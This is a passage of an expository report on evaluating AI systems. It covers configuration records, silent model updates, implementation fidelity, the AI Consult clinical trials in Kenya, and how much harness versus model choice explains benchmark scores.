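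Researchers often leave these items out. Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of medical trials of generative AI and found that 23% fully reported the version, 34% fully reported human interaction with the inputs, and none fully reported how they handled poor inputs. A report had to answer every part of an item to count as fully reporting it. With credit for partial answers, the figure rises to 69% for human interaction but only 5% for poor inputs.

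The standard also has no item for the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the sampling settings or the method of access. Its developers excluded systems that keep learning during use because healthcare had no real examples in 2020. An agent with memory raises a similar problem today, since its behaviour can change from week to week while its weights stay fixed. A trial of an office agent therefore needs the CONSORT-AI items on people and inputs as well as the technical fields.

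### Silent updates

Even a complete record can go out of date during a test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers change a model's weights, safety policies or servers without changing the address customers use to reach it.

The basic precaution is version pinning, which means requesting a fixed version by its full identifier. A short name may or may not refer to a fixed version. According to Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-6 does, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated version of that model. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that such pointers usually moved within a week of a new release.

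Pinning relies on the provider's word, but customers can partly check it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, devised a cheap test. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a probability, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because servers process several customers' requests together. The researchers therefore send the single letter "x" several times on each of two dates and compare the averages:

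S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two dates, and n is the number of tokens. The test then shuffles the responses between the dates many times and recalculates S each time. If very few shuffles produce a value as large as the original S, something has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. Checking one endpoint hourly would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned the numbers the test needs. The test also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, or show whether a change affects anyone's work.

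Repeated reference tasks are better for that last question. *RADE* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of requests through consecutive versions of a system and calculating the share that end differently:

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives request x, such as a refund or a handover to staff. If 14 of 200 stored refund requests end in a different type of outcome after an update, D is 7%. The retailer should first run the set twice without changing anything, to see how much results normally vary between runs. Someone still has to read the changed cases and score the answers, because a high D may reflect an improvement and answers can be wrong even when the type of outcome stays the same.

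*Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block an update until it passes such tests. Gates work for updates the deployer chooses to install, but after a silent update, the deployer can only detect the change and decide what to do with the affected results.

### The costs of disclosure

Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vendors compete on their harnesses, and Rombaut had to leave Claude Code out of his comparison because Anthropic had not published its source code. A company can keep the full record internally, show it to an auditor and publish a summary. It can also publish a hash of each withheld file (a short code calculated from the file's contents) so an auditor can later confirm that nobody altered the file. Outside readers would still not know how much a secret prompt contributed to the score.

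Security is also a good reason to withhold some details. The Harness Card includes rules on permitted actions and on handling passwords and keys, and publishing these rules would help an attacker. A public summary can state, for example, that large refunds need approval without giving the threshold.

A more ordinary risk is that nobody reads the record. The example card in the paper by Zhang and colleagues has seven lines, but the full specification of their harnesses takes 25. HEPTABench's software saves the settings automatically and produces a short summary of each run, which avoids much of the work. A program can then compare two records and show only the lines that differ.

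It is safer to record every setting and filter the record later, because sources disagree about which settings affect behaviour. *AgentCompass* treats the number of tasks running at once as having no effect, so changing it doesn't invalidate earlier results. Anthropic lists the same setting among those that could influence a score. The record should also include how many configurations the evaluator tried, because a fully disclosed harness may still be the one that scored highest by luck out of twenty.

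### A completed record

This record describes an invented assistant that drafts replies to clients' emails at a firm of surveyors.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test dates | 5–30 October 2026 |
| Model | Requested larch-3; received larch-3-2026-08-11 throughout |
| Run settings | Temperature 0.3; medium reasoning effort |
| Provider | The model's developer, through its programming interface |
| Harness | MailDesk 4.2.1; 4.2.2 from 21 October; prompts saved and unchanged |
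| Tools | Search mailbox, read calendar, save draft |
| Context limit | 60,000 tokens; older emails summarised beyond that |
| Memory | Empty on 5 October; kept between sessions; copied every Friday |
| Permissions | Can save drafts but not send them; staff approve every email |
| Connected data | Shared mailbox, calendars, price list of 1 September |
| Computing resources | 2 processors; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, 12 GB limit |
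| Limits per email | 20 steps, 90 seconds, £0.10 |
| Users and training | 14 office staff; 12 attended a one-hour session |
| Workflow | Staff open the draft, edit it and send it; urgent emails skip the assistant |
| Poor inputs | Unreadable attachments go to staff and count as failures |
| Configurations tried | 3, on emails from September |
| Reference tasks | 50 stored emails, run on Mondays with empty memory and fixed copies of the connected data |
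| Changed outcomes | 2 between two runs on 5 October; then 1, 2 and 9 in the following weeks |

The jump to nine came on 26 October, after the harness update on 21 October. The firm should report results from before and after the update separately, and rerun the stored emails in MailDesk 4.2.1. If the old outcomes return, the update probably caused the jump. If they don't, the firm should suspect an unannounced change by the provider.

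## Checking that the system was delivered and used as described

The surveyors' record shows which assistant the firm set up in October, but not whether the calendar tool worked every day, how many emails got a draft, or whether anyone opened the drafts. If clients waited as long for replies as they had in September, the firm would need those facts before blaming the model. People who evaluate school and health programmes have had the same problem for decades, and much of what they have learned applies to AI.

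### Judging a programme that nobody received

*A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) argues that unless evaluators measure whether a programme was delivered as intended, they can't tell a useless programme from a good one that hardly anyone received. Judging a programme ineffective when it never reached its participants is a type III error, a term the paper takes from Dobson and Cook (1980). The name extends the statistical terms type I error (finding an effect that doesn't exist) and type II error (missing one that does). A larger sample doesn't prevent a type III error, because even accurate numbers may describe something other than the programme.

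The manager in the kettle case made this error by judging how the model handled refunds when its login didn't allow it to issue any. The same error can happen when the software works properly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for picking the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. Comparing the later employment of jobseekers whose caseworkers had the tool with that of jobseekers whose caseworkers didn't would show the effect of offering the tool, but it would show almost nothing about whether the recommendations were good.

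The main evidence that fidelity affects results comes from programmes for children and teenagers. *Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) reviewed 542 interventions, 483 of them through five earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). In one meta-analysis of 59 mentoring studies, programmes that monitored their own implementation had an average effect size of 0.18, against 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring. Of the remaining 59 interventions, which were examined individually, 45 showed a significant link between better implementation and at least half of the outcomes.

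Their most dramatic figure needs more caution because it was projected rather than observed. Across 46 drug-prevention programmes, the average effect size was 0.02, which is practically nothing. Researchers used a regression to project the effect if every site had delivered its programme consistently and intensively, and if the comparison groups had received no other help. The result was 0.24, which is 12 times as large, but almost any useful effect is a large multiple of 0.02. Much of the other evidence is correlational. A school that delivers every lesson may also have better teachers, whose pupils would have done well anyway.

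Durlak and DuPre's review found that programmes often worked with implementation levels of around 60%. Few studies got above 80%, and none recorded 100% for every provider. Providers in the same study commonly differed by 20 to 40 percentage points, so an average can hide a branch that didn't implement the programme at all. The review also recommends monitoring the comparison group, which often gets some other form of help. In an office trial of an AI assistant, for example, the staff without it may be using a chatbot on their phones.

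### What to count in an AI deployment

Carroll and colleagues define fidelity as adherence, which has four parts: content (the programme's "active ingredients"), coverage (the share of the intended people who receive it), frequency (how often they receive it) and duration (for how long). In one residential treatment programme for teenagers, staff logs showed only about half of the prescribed hours.

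Four other factors, called moderators, can raise or lower adherence. They are the complexity of the programme, the help given to those who deliver it, the quality of delivery, and how well participants respond. The table lists measurements of all eight factors for an AI tool, with invented figures for the surveyors' assistant.

| Part of the framework | What to measure | Surveyors' assistant in October |
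|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the intended version, tools and data were live | Calendar tool down on 3 of 20 working days |
| Coverage | Share of eligible cases the system reached | Drafts for 1,260 of 1,800 eligible emails |
| Frequency | Uses per person per week | 13.5 drafts opened on average; two people opened none |
| Duration | How long the system ran and people kept using it | 20 working days; 11 of 14 staff still using it in the last week |
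| Complexity | Extra steps and decisions for the user | Two more clicks per email |
| Help given | Training, support and feedback | One-hour session; 12 of 14 attended |
| Quality of delivery | Delays, outages and display faults | 15% of drafts arrived after staff had begun to reply |
| Response | Share of outputs that people accept, edit or reject | Staff sent 504 of the 756 drafts they opened |

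The assistant wrote drafts for 70% of eligible emails. Staff opened 60% of those drafts and sent two thirds of the ones they opened, so its text reached clients in 28% of eligible cases. The supplier could truthfully report coverage of 70%, and a sceptical partner in the firm 28%. Publishing the count at each step avoids this dispute and shows where the losses occur.

Logs supply most of these counts, which is an advantage over school research, where researchers have to send observers into classrooms or trust teachers' reports about themselves. In one drug-prevention study in the review by Durlak and DuPre, observers' ratings of delivery were linked to all three outcomes, while the providers' own reports were linked to none. But a log can show only that a draft was open on someone's screen, not whether they read it.

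Carroll and colleagues argue that a programme can succeed without full adherence if people deliver its essential components, which researchers can look for by comparing outcomes across studies that delivered different parts. Until researchers know which parts are essential, they should aim for fidelity to the whole programme. This search is much faster with software, because an evaluator can switch off one component and rerun the same tasks overnight. But reruns without users can miss components that matter only to people. Designers of a medical tool in Kenya found that clinicians whose notes had no problems kept waiting in case an alert was coming, so they added a green tick. A test on stored cases would have shown no benefit from the tick, because it contained no medical advice.

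### Where the comparison with programmes breaks down

The delivery of a school programme varies between classrooms because a teacher can skip a lesson or teach it badly. With an AI tool, two members of staff can use the same version and still get different answers to the same question. A log confirming the version on every computer would show perfect adherence in content but would not record this variation. The evaluator also needs to run stored cases repeatedly, such as the surveyors' 50 emails, and check a sample of real outputs.

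"Quality of delivery" is harder to apply to AI. A programme may still be good even if a counsellor runs a session badly, but a model's bad advice is part of what the evaluator is testing. A supplier who could count wrong answers as poor implementation could excuse any failure. A safer rule is to count only problems that keep an output from reaching the user on time and in the intended form as delivery faults, and to treat the content of the output as a result. The evaluator should set this rule before seeing any outcomes.

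Overrides are similarly ambiguous, since staff may reject a suggestion because they are busy or because it is wrong. High acceptance isn't necessarily good either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics where an AI tool commented on clinicians' notes. The tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. But in 62% of all the cases, clinicians changed nothing after seeing the tool's comments, although its treatment guidance almost always matched local guidelines. The acceptance rate alone could support either a good or a bad verdict on the tool, so someone with the relevant expertise has to read a sample of accepted and rejected outputs.

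### Strict fidelity or local adaptation

Some researchers think good sites adapt a programme, while others think every site should deliver it in exactly the same way, because if every site changes it, nobody knows what the trial tested. *Intervention description is not enough*, a case study of seven trials of complex interventions, found that the number and length of sessions participants received varied widely and in ways the plans hadn't specified. In one trial, the lead investigator reported that the two treatments might be less distinct than intended.

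However, all three studies in Durlak and DuPre's review that measured adaptation linked it to better outcomes. Three studies are not many, and staff who adapt a programme well may be better at their jobs in general. Carroll and colleagues take a middle position and let sites change anything except the essential components.

As *Did the trial kill the intervention?* explains, Hawe, Shiell and Riley proposed a different solution in 2004, which was to standardise the function of each part of an intervention rather than its form. If a trial includes a leaflet about diabetes, standardising the form means handing out the same leaflet everywhere, while standardising the function means making sure that patients everywhere understand their treatment, which might take a leaflet in one clinic and a conversation in Somali in another. *Exposing the key functions of a complex intervention for shared care*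 describes a British mental health trial that combined the two approaches. Every site had trained facilitators, a toolkit and payments to GP practices, but functions such as case discussion and patient review took different forms at different sites.

The proposal's weakness is that it's hard to check whether a site has fulfilled a function. Counting leaflets is easy, but finding out whether patients understand their treatment requires a test. Draft standards from an American research funder, presented in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, would require researchers to define the core functions, specify how sites may change the form, and record the changes. Brian Mittman goes further in *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, arguing that "fidelity" and "adaptation" either don't apply to complex health interventions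 or need substantial redefinition. That seems too strong for AI systems. An evaluator can check the model version and harness for exact fidelity with little effort, and judge the parts that depend on people, such as training, by whether they fulfil their functions.

### The same prompt or the same quality of tuning

Prompts are the difficult case, because copying them exactly is easy but may not be fair. Suppose the retailer has spent six months refining its instructions for the old model. With those instructions, the old model settles 62% of refund requests correctly and the new one 58%. A developer then spends 20 hours adjusting the instructions for each model, and the old model's score rises to 63% and the new one's to 70%.

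The retailer would get 58% if it switched models on Monday and changed nothing else, and could expect 70% after some work. Reporting only the first pair of scores as a comparison of the models would be misleading, because the shared prompt works better for one model than the other. Menzo and colleagues' physics agents are a real example of this problem, since some of them never used their tools until a short instruction told them to.

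The shared prompt still has advantages. It takes no extra work, anyone can check it, and an evaluator can't refine it to suit a favoured model. Tuning each model separately gives up those protections, and nobody can directly measure whether two prompts are equally good. It is easier to equalise the effort spent on each. *A randomized trial to evaluate a complex, co-created, culture-sensitive intervention*, a protocol for a diabetes trial among immigrants, lets its centres tailor the programme but standardises it by function and by the extra resources it needs. The retailer could similarly give each model the same number of tuning hours, the same budget for test runs and the same practice cases, then score both on new cases. Equal effort can still produce unequal tuning if the developer knows one model much better, so the report should include who did the work and how the scores changed during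 tuning.

The functions also need to be worded so that they don't include the outcome being tested. For example, a reasonable function for a prompt is that the model can identify its tools and read the returns policy, which a few test cases can check. If the function were instead that the model settles refunds correctly, an evaluator who kept adjusting each prompt until both models fulfilled it would remove the difference the test was meant to find.

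### From the effect of an offer to the effect on users

Fidelity data also help with a common question about trials in which many people ignore the tool. Suppose a company randomly offers an assistant to half its staff, and 40% of them use it. The average quality score is 58 among those with the offer and 54 among those without, so the intention-to-treat effect is 4 points. This average includes the 60% who never used the assistant. If the offer did nothing for them, the whole gain came from the users:

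Effect on users = intention-to-treat effect / share who used it = 4 / 0.40 = 10 points

Comparing users with non-users in the offered group would give a different answer. Suppose the users average 70 and the non-users 50, which gives the overall 58. The 20-point gap is twice the true effect, because the people who chose to use the assistant were already stronger and would have scored 60 without it. Random assignment avoids this problem because the group without the offer contains about the same proportion of people who would have chosen to use it.

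If some staff use the assistant without being offered it, the divisor becomes the difference in use between the groups. With 10% use in the comparison group, the estimate is 4 / (0.40 − 0.10), or about 13 points. This estimate applies to people who use the assistant only if the company offers it, and it assumes that the offer discourages nobody from using it. Dividing doesn't make the evidence stronger. If the 4-point effect has a 95% interval from 1 to 7, dividing by 0.40 gives a 10-point effect with an interval from 2.5 to 17.5, even if the company knows the 40% exactly.

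The calculation depends on the offer affecting outcomes only through use. Cook, Shadish and Wong (2008) describe this as the main assumption of the instrumental-variables method, to which the calculation belongs. It fails in several ordinary situations:

- The offer comes with training that is useful by itself. If the training adds 1 point to everyone's score, only 3 points come from use, and the effect on users is 7.5 points.
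- The offer gets in the way of people who don't use the tool. If dismissing pop-ups costs each non-user 1 point, users must have gained 11.5 points to produce the same average.
- Users pass on what they learn. If colleagues in the offered group benefit, the calculation credits their gains to the users. If colleagues in the comparison group benefit, the measured effect shrinks.
- The definition of use is too narrow. If "use" means opening the assistant every week, people who open it once a month count as non-users, and any benefit they get inflates the estimate for everyone else.

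The 10-point figure therefore depends on an assumption that the 4-point figure does not. A company deciding whether to offer the assistant to similar staff in the same way can use the 4-point figure directly.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The green tick came from AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan clinics, which is one of the best-documented cases of the same model being used with different levels of support. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced a first version in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get comments on a visit. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that they did so in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, though use rose from 4% to 47% over that period. It warns that such tools depend on clinicians realising that they need help, which overconfident clinicians may not.

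In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version that served the same purpose but ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the patient's record. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell meant optional advice, and a red pop-up required the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician still made every decision. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly for its speed because late advice was of little use.

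*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda gave the new version to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

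February was an induction period with initial training but no active effort to increase use. From March, Penda had respected colleagues in each clinic promote and explain the tool, coached individual clinicians, praised those who used it well, and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool in each period, with 95% intervals in brackets.

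| Type of error | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, there were about seven fewer treatment errors and between five and six fewer diagnostic errors per 100 visits during the main period.

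Penda's best measure of fidelity was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last response on some part of the visit was still red. Penda could also calculate this share for clinicians without the tool, because the software ran during their visits and stored the alerts without showing them. At the start the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. It later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Someone who looked only at the first weeks could easily have concluded that GPT-4o wasn't good enough for the job.

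Active support probably contributed to the larger reductions in the main period, which Korom and colleagues treat as evidence of its value, but the comparison can't show how much it helped. During February, Penda also rewrote prompts, adjusted alert thresholds and rebuilt the code so that responses arrived in under three seconds on average. Early on, red alerts didn't appear reliably. In one case, a baby with low oxygen levels died after the tool had produced several red alerts, and investigators couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them. Clinicians also had more practice by March. The model stayed the same, so the improvement reflects the combined effect of the configuration changes, the support and the extra experience.

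Some of the change may also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a change this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the tool's true effect on treatment errors had stayed the same. Penda could have isolated the effect of the support by finishing the software first and then coaching a random half of the clinicians who had it.

The physicians also rated only what clinicians wrote down, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the reduction, especially in history-taking, may reflect better records rather than better care. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

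These results all measure the effect of having access to the tool. Dividing them by the share of alerts that clinicians acted on would violate the assumption behind the 10-point calculation, because clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits that produced a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but didn't fall in the other group, so some of the benefit came in visits with no alert to act on. One clinician also described a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues who didn't have the tool.

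### The later trial

A second study, designed mainly to measure patients' outcomes, began four days after the first one ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that this trial randomised 103 clinicians in 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death, emergency care and return visits for unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

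After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, but didn't mention that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment probably matters because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the other.

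The tool clearly reached the clinicians' work, so it would be wrong to dismiss this result as a type III error. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured the effect of access under routine conditions. Full compliance might have produced a larger effect.

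A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult, which the researchers recorded as 45 protocol violations. The analysis also left out 254 visits because of other departures from the protocol, although an intention-to-treat analysis would normally keep them. These visits were split almost evenly between the groups, so leaving them out is unlikely to have changed the result much.

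Earlier exposure may have mattered more. Penda has just over 100 clinicians, so many of those in the comparison group had presumably used AI Consult in the first study a few days before. If they kept habits they learned from the tool, the trial would underestimate what it does for clinicians who have never had it. Even without that problem, the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, because its designers chose its size assuming the tool would halve treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

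## Running several models in several harnesses

The first Nairobi study used the same model throughout, so it can't show whether a different model would have helped the clinicians more. Penda would need new patients to test each additional model in a trial. An evaluator with stored tasks can compare models much more easily by running the same tasks with several models in several harnesses.

### The two designs

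In a locked-harness design, every model runs in the same harness. The retailer could put five models into its existing support software, give each the same 200 old refund requests and rank the results. Any differences too large to be due to chance come from the models, but the ranking may not hold in other software. In a factorial design, every model runs in every harness, so five models and three harnesses make 15 combinations. This design costs more to run but shows whether the ranking changes with the harness.

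In their paper on disclosing the harness, Zhang and colleagues accept either design for comparing models. They require a factorial design to include at least two models and two harnesses, as in the retailer's table of success rates from 40% to 85%.

Everything except the model and the harness has to stay the same, so the evaluator must decide what counts as the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, fixes the tasks, model version, servers, context window, time limit and random seeds. It varies the prompts, tool formats, and rules for retrying and stopping, which it counts as part of the harness. Zhang and colleagues also vary the context limit, so their "harness effect" includes the effect of changing that limit.

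A small factorial experiment is affordable. Zhang and colleagues ran each of three models in each of three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, with two attempts at each task. The 1,800 attempts cost $216.

### Dividing up the differences

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in that experiment.

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
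| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

A two-way decomposition treats each score as a sum of four parts:

Score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is the model's average score minus the overall average, and the harness effect is the same calculation for the harness. The interaction is the actual score minus the sum of the overall average and these two effects. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, the overall average is 58.1, the model effect is 0.1 and the harness effect is 5.1. Those add up to about 63.2, but the actual score was 65.5, so the interaction is 2.3 points.

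To compare the three sources of variation, an evaluator squares each effect and adds up the squares over all nine scores:

- Harness: 3 × (4.94² + 0.11² + 5.06²) ≈ 150.1
- Model: 3 × (0.06² + 0.89² + 0.94²) ≈ 5.1
- Interaction: the nine squared remainders add up to about 16.3

The harness accounts for 88% of the total, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

Zhang and colleagues report a different figure, that harness variance was 7.8 times model variance. They calculate how much each model's score varies across harnesses and average the results, then do the same for each harness across models. Both averages include the interaction, because one model's three scores differ partly through effects peculiar to that model:

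(150.1 + 16.3) / (5.1 + 16.3) ≈ 7.8

About three quarters of what they call model variance is therefore interaction. Excluding the interaction from both terms would raise the ratio to about 30, so their method doesn't exaggerate the harness's importance in this experiment. The choice of models and harnesses matters much more.

### How the choice of models and harnesses changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues chose these three models because they scored almost the same on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so a small model effect was likely from the start. They also made the minimal harness deliberately bare, so it didn't retry after a tool failed, summarise old steps or check the agent's output. Excluding that harness lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3.

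Suppose the paper had included a fourth model that scored about 20 points below the average in every harness, with 33, 38 and 43. The sum of squares for the model would rise from 5 to about 915. The sum for the harness would rise only to about 200, because of the extra row, and the interaction would stay at about 16. By the paper's formula, the ratio would be 0.23 instead of 7.8, even though the harnesses would be the same.

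Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 is universal. They limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability, which is reasonable because a buyer often has to choose between a few leading models with similar scores. They also admit that they judged similarity from a leaderboard whose scores depend on harnesses. But the claim that the harness matters more than the model is still about a particular set of models and harnesses. Hardy and colleagues make a related point about reliability, that a benchmark that ranked a wide range of older models well may still fail to separate today's best.

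Measured interactions between models and harnesses also depend on which models are included. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash in the Goose harness scored 4.6 points higher than the model and harness averages predicted. Leaving one other model out of the calculation reduced the difference to 1.9 points, although GLM-5.3-Flash's own scores hadn't changed.

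A buyer should look at the scores of the model and harness combinations on offer, because the share of variance due to the model depends partly on which other models the researchers tested.

### Ranking reversals

Three models and three harnesses give nine ways to compare two models across two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking reversed in six of them. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. In the first of the two runs, those models were tied, so only three reversals remained. Each of these involves a lead of no more than three points in at least one harness.

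The totals from the two runs of each combination never differed by more than one task, so they were stable when the same tasks were repeated. A different set of 100 tasks could still produce a different ranking. If two models get different results on 16 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 4 points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to the choice of tasks.

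Other experiments have found larger reversals. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory (a different team) ran four models in four harnesses. On 45 programming tasks with four attempts at each, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 5.6 points in the Codex CLI harness but lost to it by 30.6 points in OpenCode. DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI might disappear on a new set of tasks, but a 36-point change in the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

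*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports a similar result from 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands harness but lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points. Someone who compared the two models only in OpenHands would have chosen the wrong one for use in any of those three.

### Large and small harness effects

Published comparisons differ widely on how much the harness appears to matter. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found some of the largest differences, using questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, also reported large gaps, as did a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI.

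The evidence for small effects includes a February 2026 comparison by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR tested its own general-purpose harnesses against Claude Code and Codex. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source harnesses on command-line tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined safety rather than skill, comparing direct questions to six models with three ways of wrapping the models in a harness.

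| Comparison | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Effect of changing the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* | 5 models, 3 harnesses | 139 questions, 3 attempts each | Up to 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7; 4 to 6 points for GPT-5.5 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 12 model settings in a specialised and a general harness | Reproducing research papers; fixing software | Specialised harness better in 20 of 24 comparisons |
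| Epoch AI | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking in different harnesses | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 and 15 points |
| METR | 2 models, each in a general harness and its maker's product | METR's own long tasks | No significant difference |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 harnesses | 50 command-line tasks | 0 to 8 points; up to 40 times the tokens per solved task |
| Gringras | 6 models, 3 harnesses and direct questions | 2,617 questions; 60,112 scored answers | 7.3 points lower in one harness, 0.8 lower in the other two |

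Some of the large figures are hard to interpret. The 28-point gap in the GAIA study leaves out attempts that a software fault interrupted, and counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The 14-point figure probably understates the real difference, because the fault mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses. But leaving the attempts out could overstate the difference if the fault was more common on difficult questions. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than how the harness organises the work.

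Kapoor and colleagues report that a web agent running Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness cost nine times as much as one running GPT-5 in SeeAct, for a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. Both the model and the harness differed between these agents. The paper's comparison of specialised and general harnesses is better evidence of the harness's effect because it used the same models in both. Zhang and colleagues quote results from the same leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks in a specialised harness and 34% in the general one.

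METR's result is different partly because METR compared good harnesses with each other. Its preliminary tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better in the simpler of its two harnesses and GPT-5 in the more complex one, so it ran each model in the one that seemed to suit it. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of METR's bootstrap samples (recalculations on randomly redrawn results), and Codex in 14.5%. Before comparing the scores, METR also looked for technical faults and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It corrected these errors, which would otherwise have counted as a harness effect.

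The products may also have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for work with a user present. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a report offering further help, although nobody was there to read it. METR's finding therefore applies to unattended work, and a harness that is no better for that could still be better for a programmer who checks in every few minutes.

An insignificant difference also doesn't prove that two harnesses are equally good. In the experiment by Vats and Golev, one 95% interval ran from 12 points worse to 8 points better, so a 10-point difference remained possible. Gringras used a stricter equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a limit set in advance. For two of the three harnesses, the data ruled out an average change of more than two points in either direction.

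Harnesses with similar success rates can still differ greatly in cost. In tests by Vats and Golev, the Goose harness used tens of thousands of tokens per solved task, and OpenCode roughly a million. Some of that difference may come from how each harness counts tokens, but a buyer would probably still notice the difference in cost sooner than a few points of accuracy.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three leading models on AI research tasks in Claude Code, their makers' own harnesses and OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order in every harness. Changing the harness shifted a model's best score from three attempts by at most 0.035, and its average score by up to 0.055. The paper concludes that the harness mainly affected how stable the results were from run to run.

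### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest apparent contradiction is that the harness accounts for 88% of the variation in the three-by-three table, while Gringras reports 0.5%. Most of the difference arises because the percentages are shares of different kinds of variation. The 88% is a share of the variation between nine averages, each based on 200 attempts. The 0.5% is a share of the variation between individual answers, each either safe or unsafe, which vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the harness, such as the difficulty of the question.

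The average safety rates in Gringras's study were 75.9% with direct questions and 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6% in the three harnesses. The variance of those four rates is 8.6 squared percentage points, compared with about 1,940 for a yes-or-no outcome that succeeds about 74% of the time. The ratio is 0.4%, a rough estimate that is close to the published figure.

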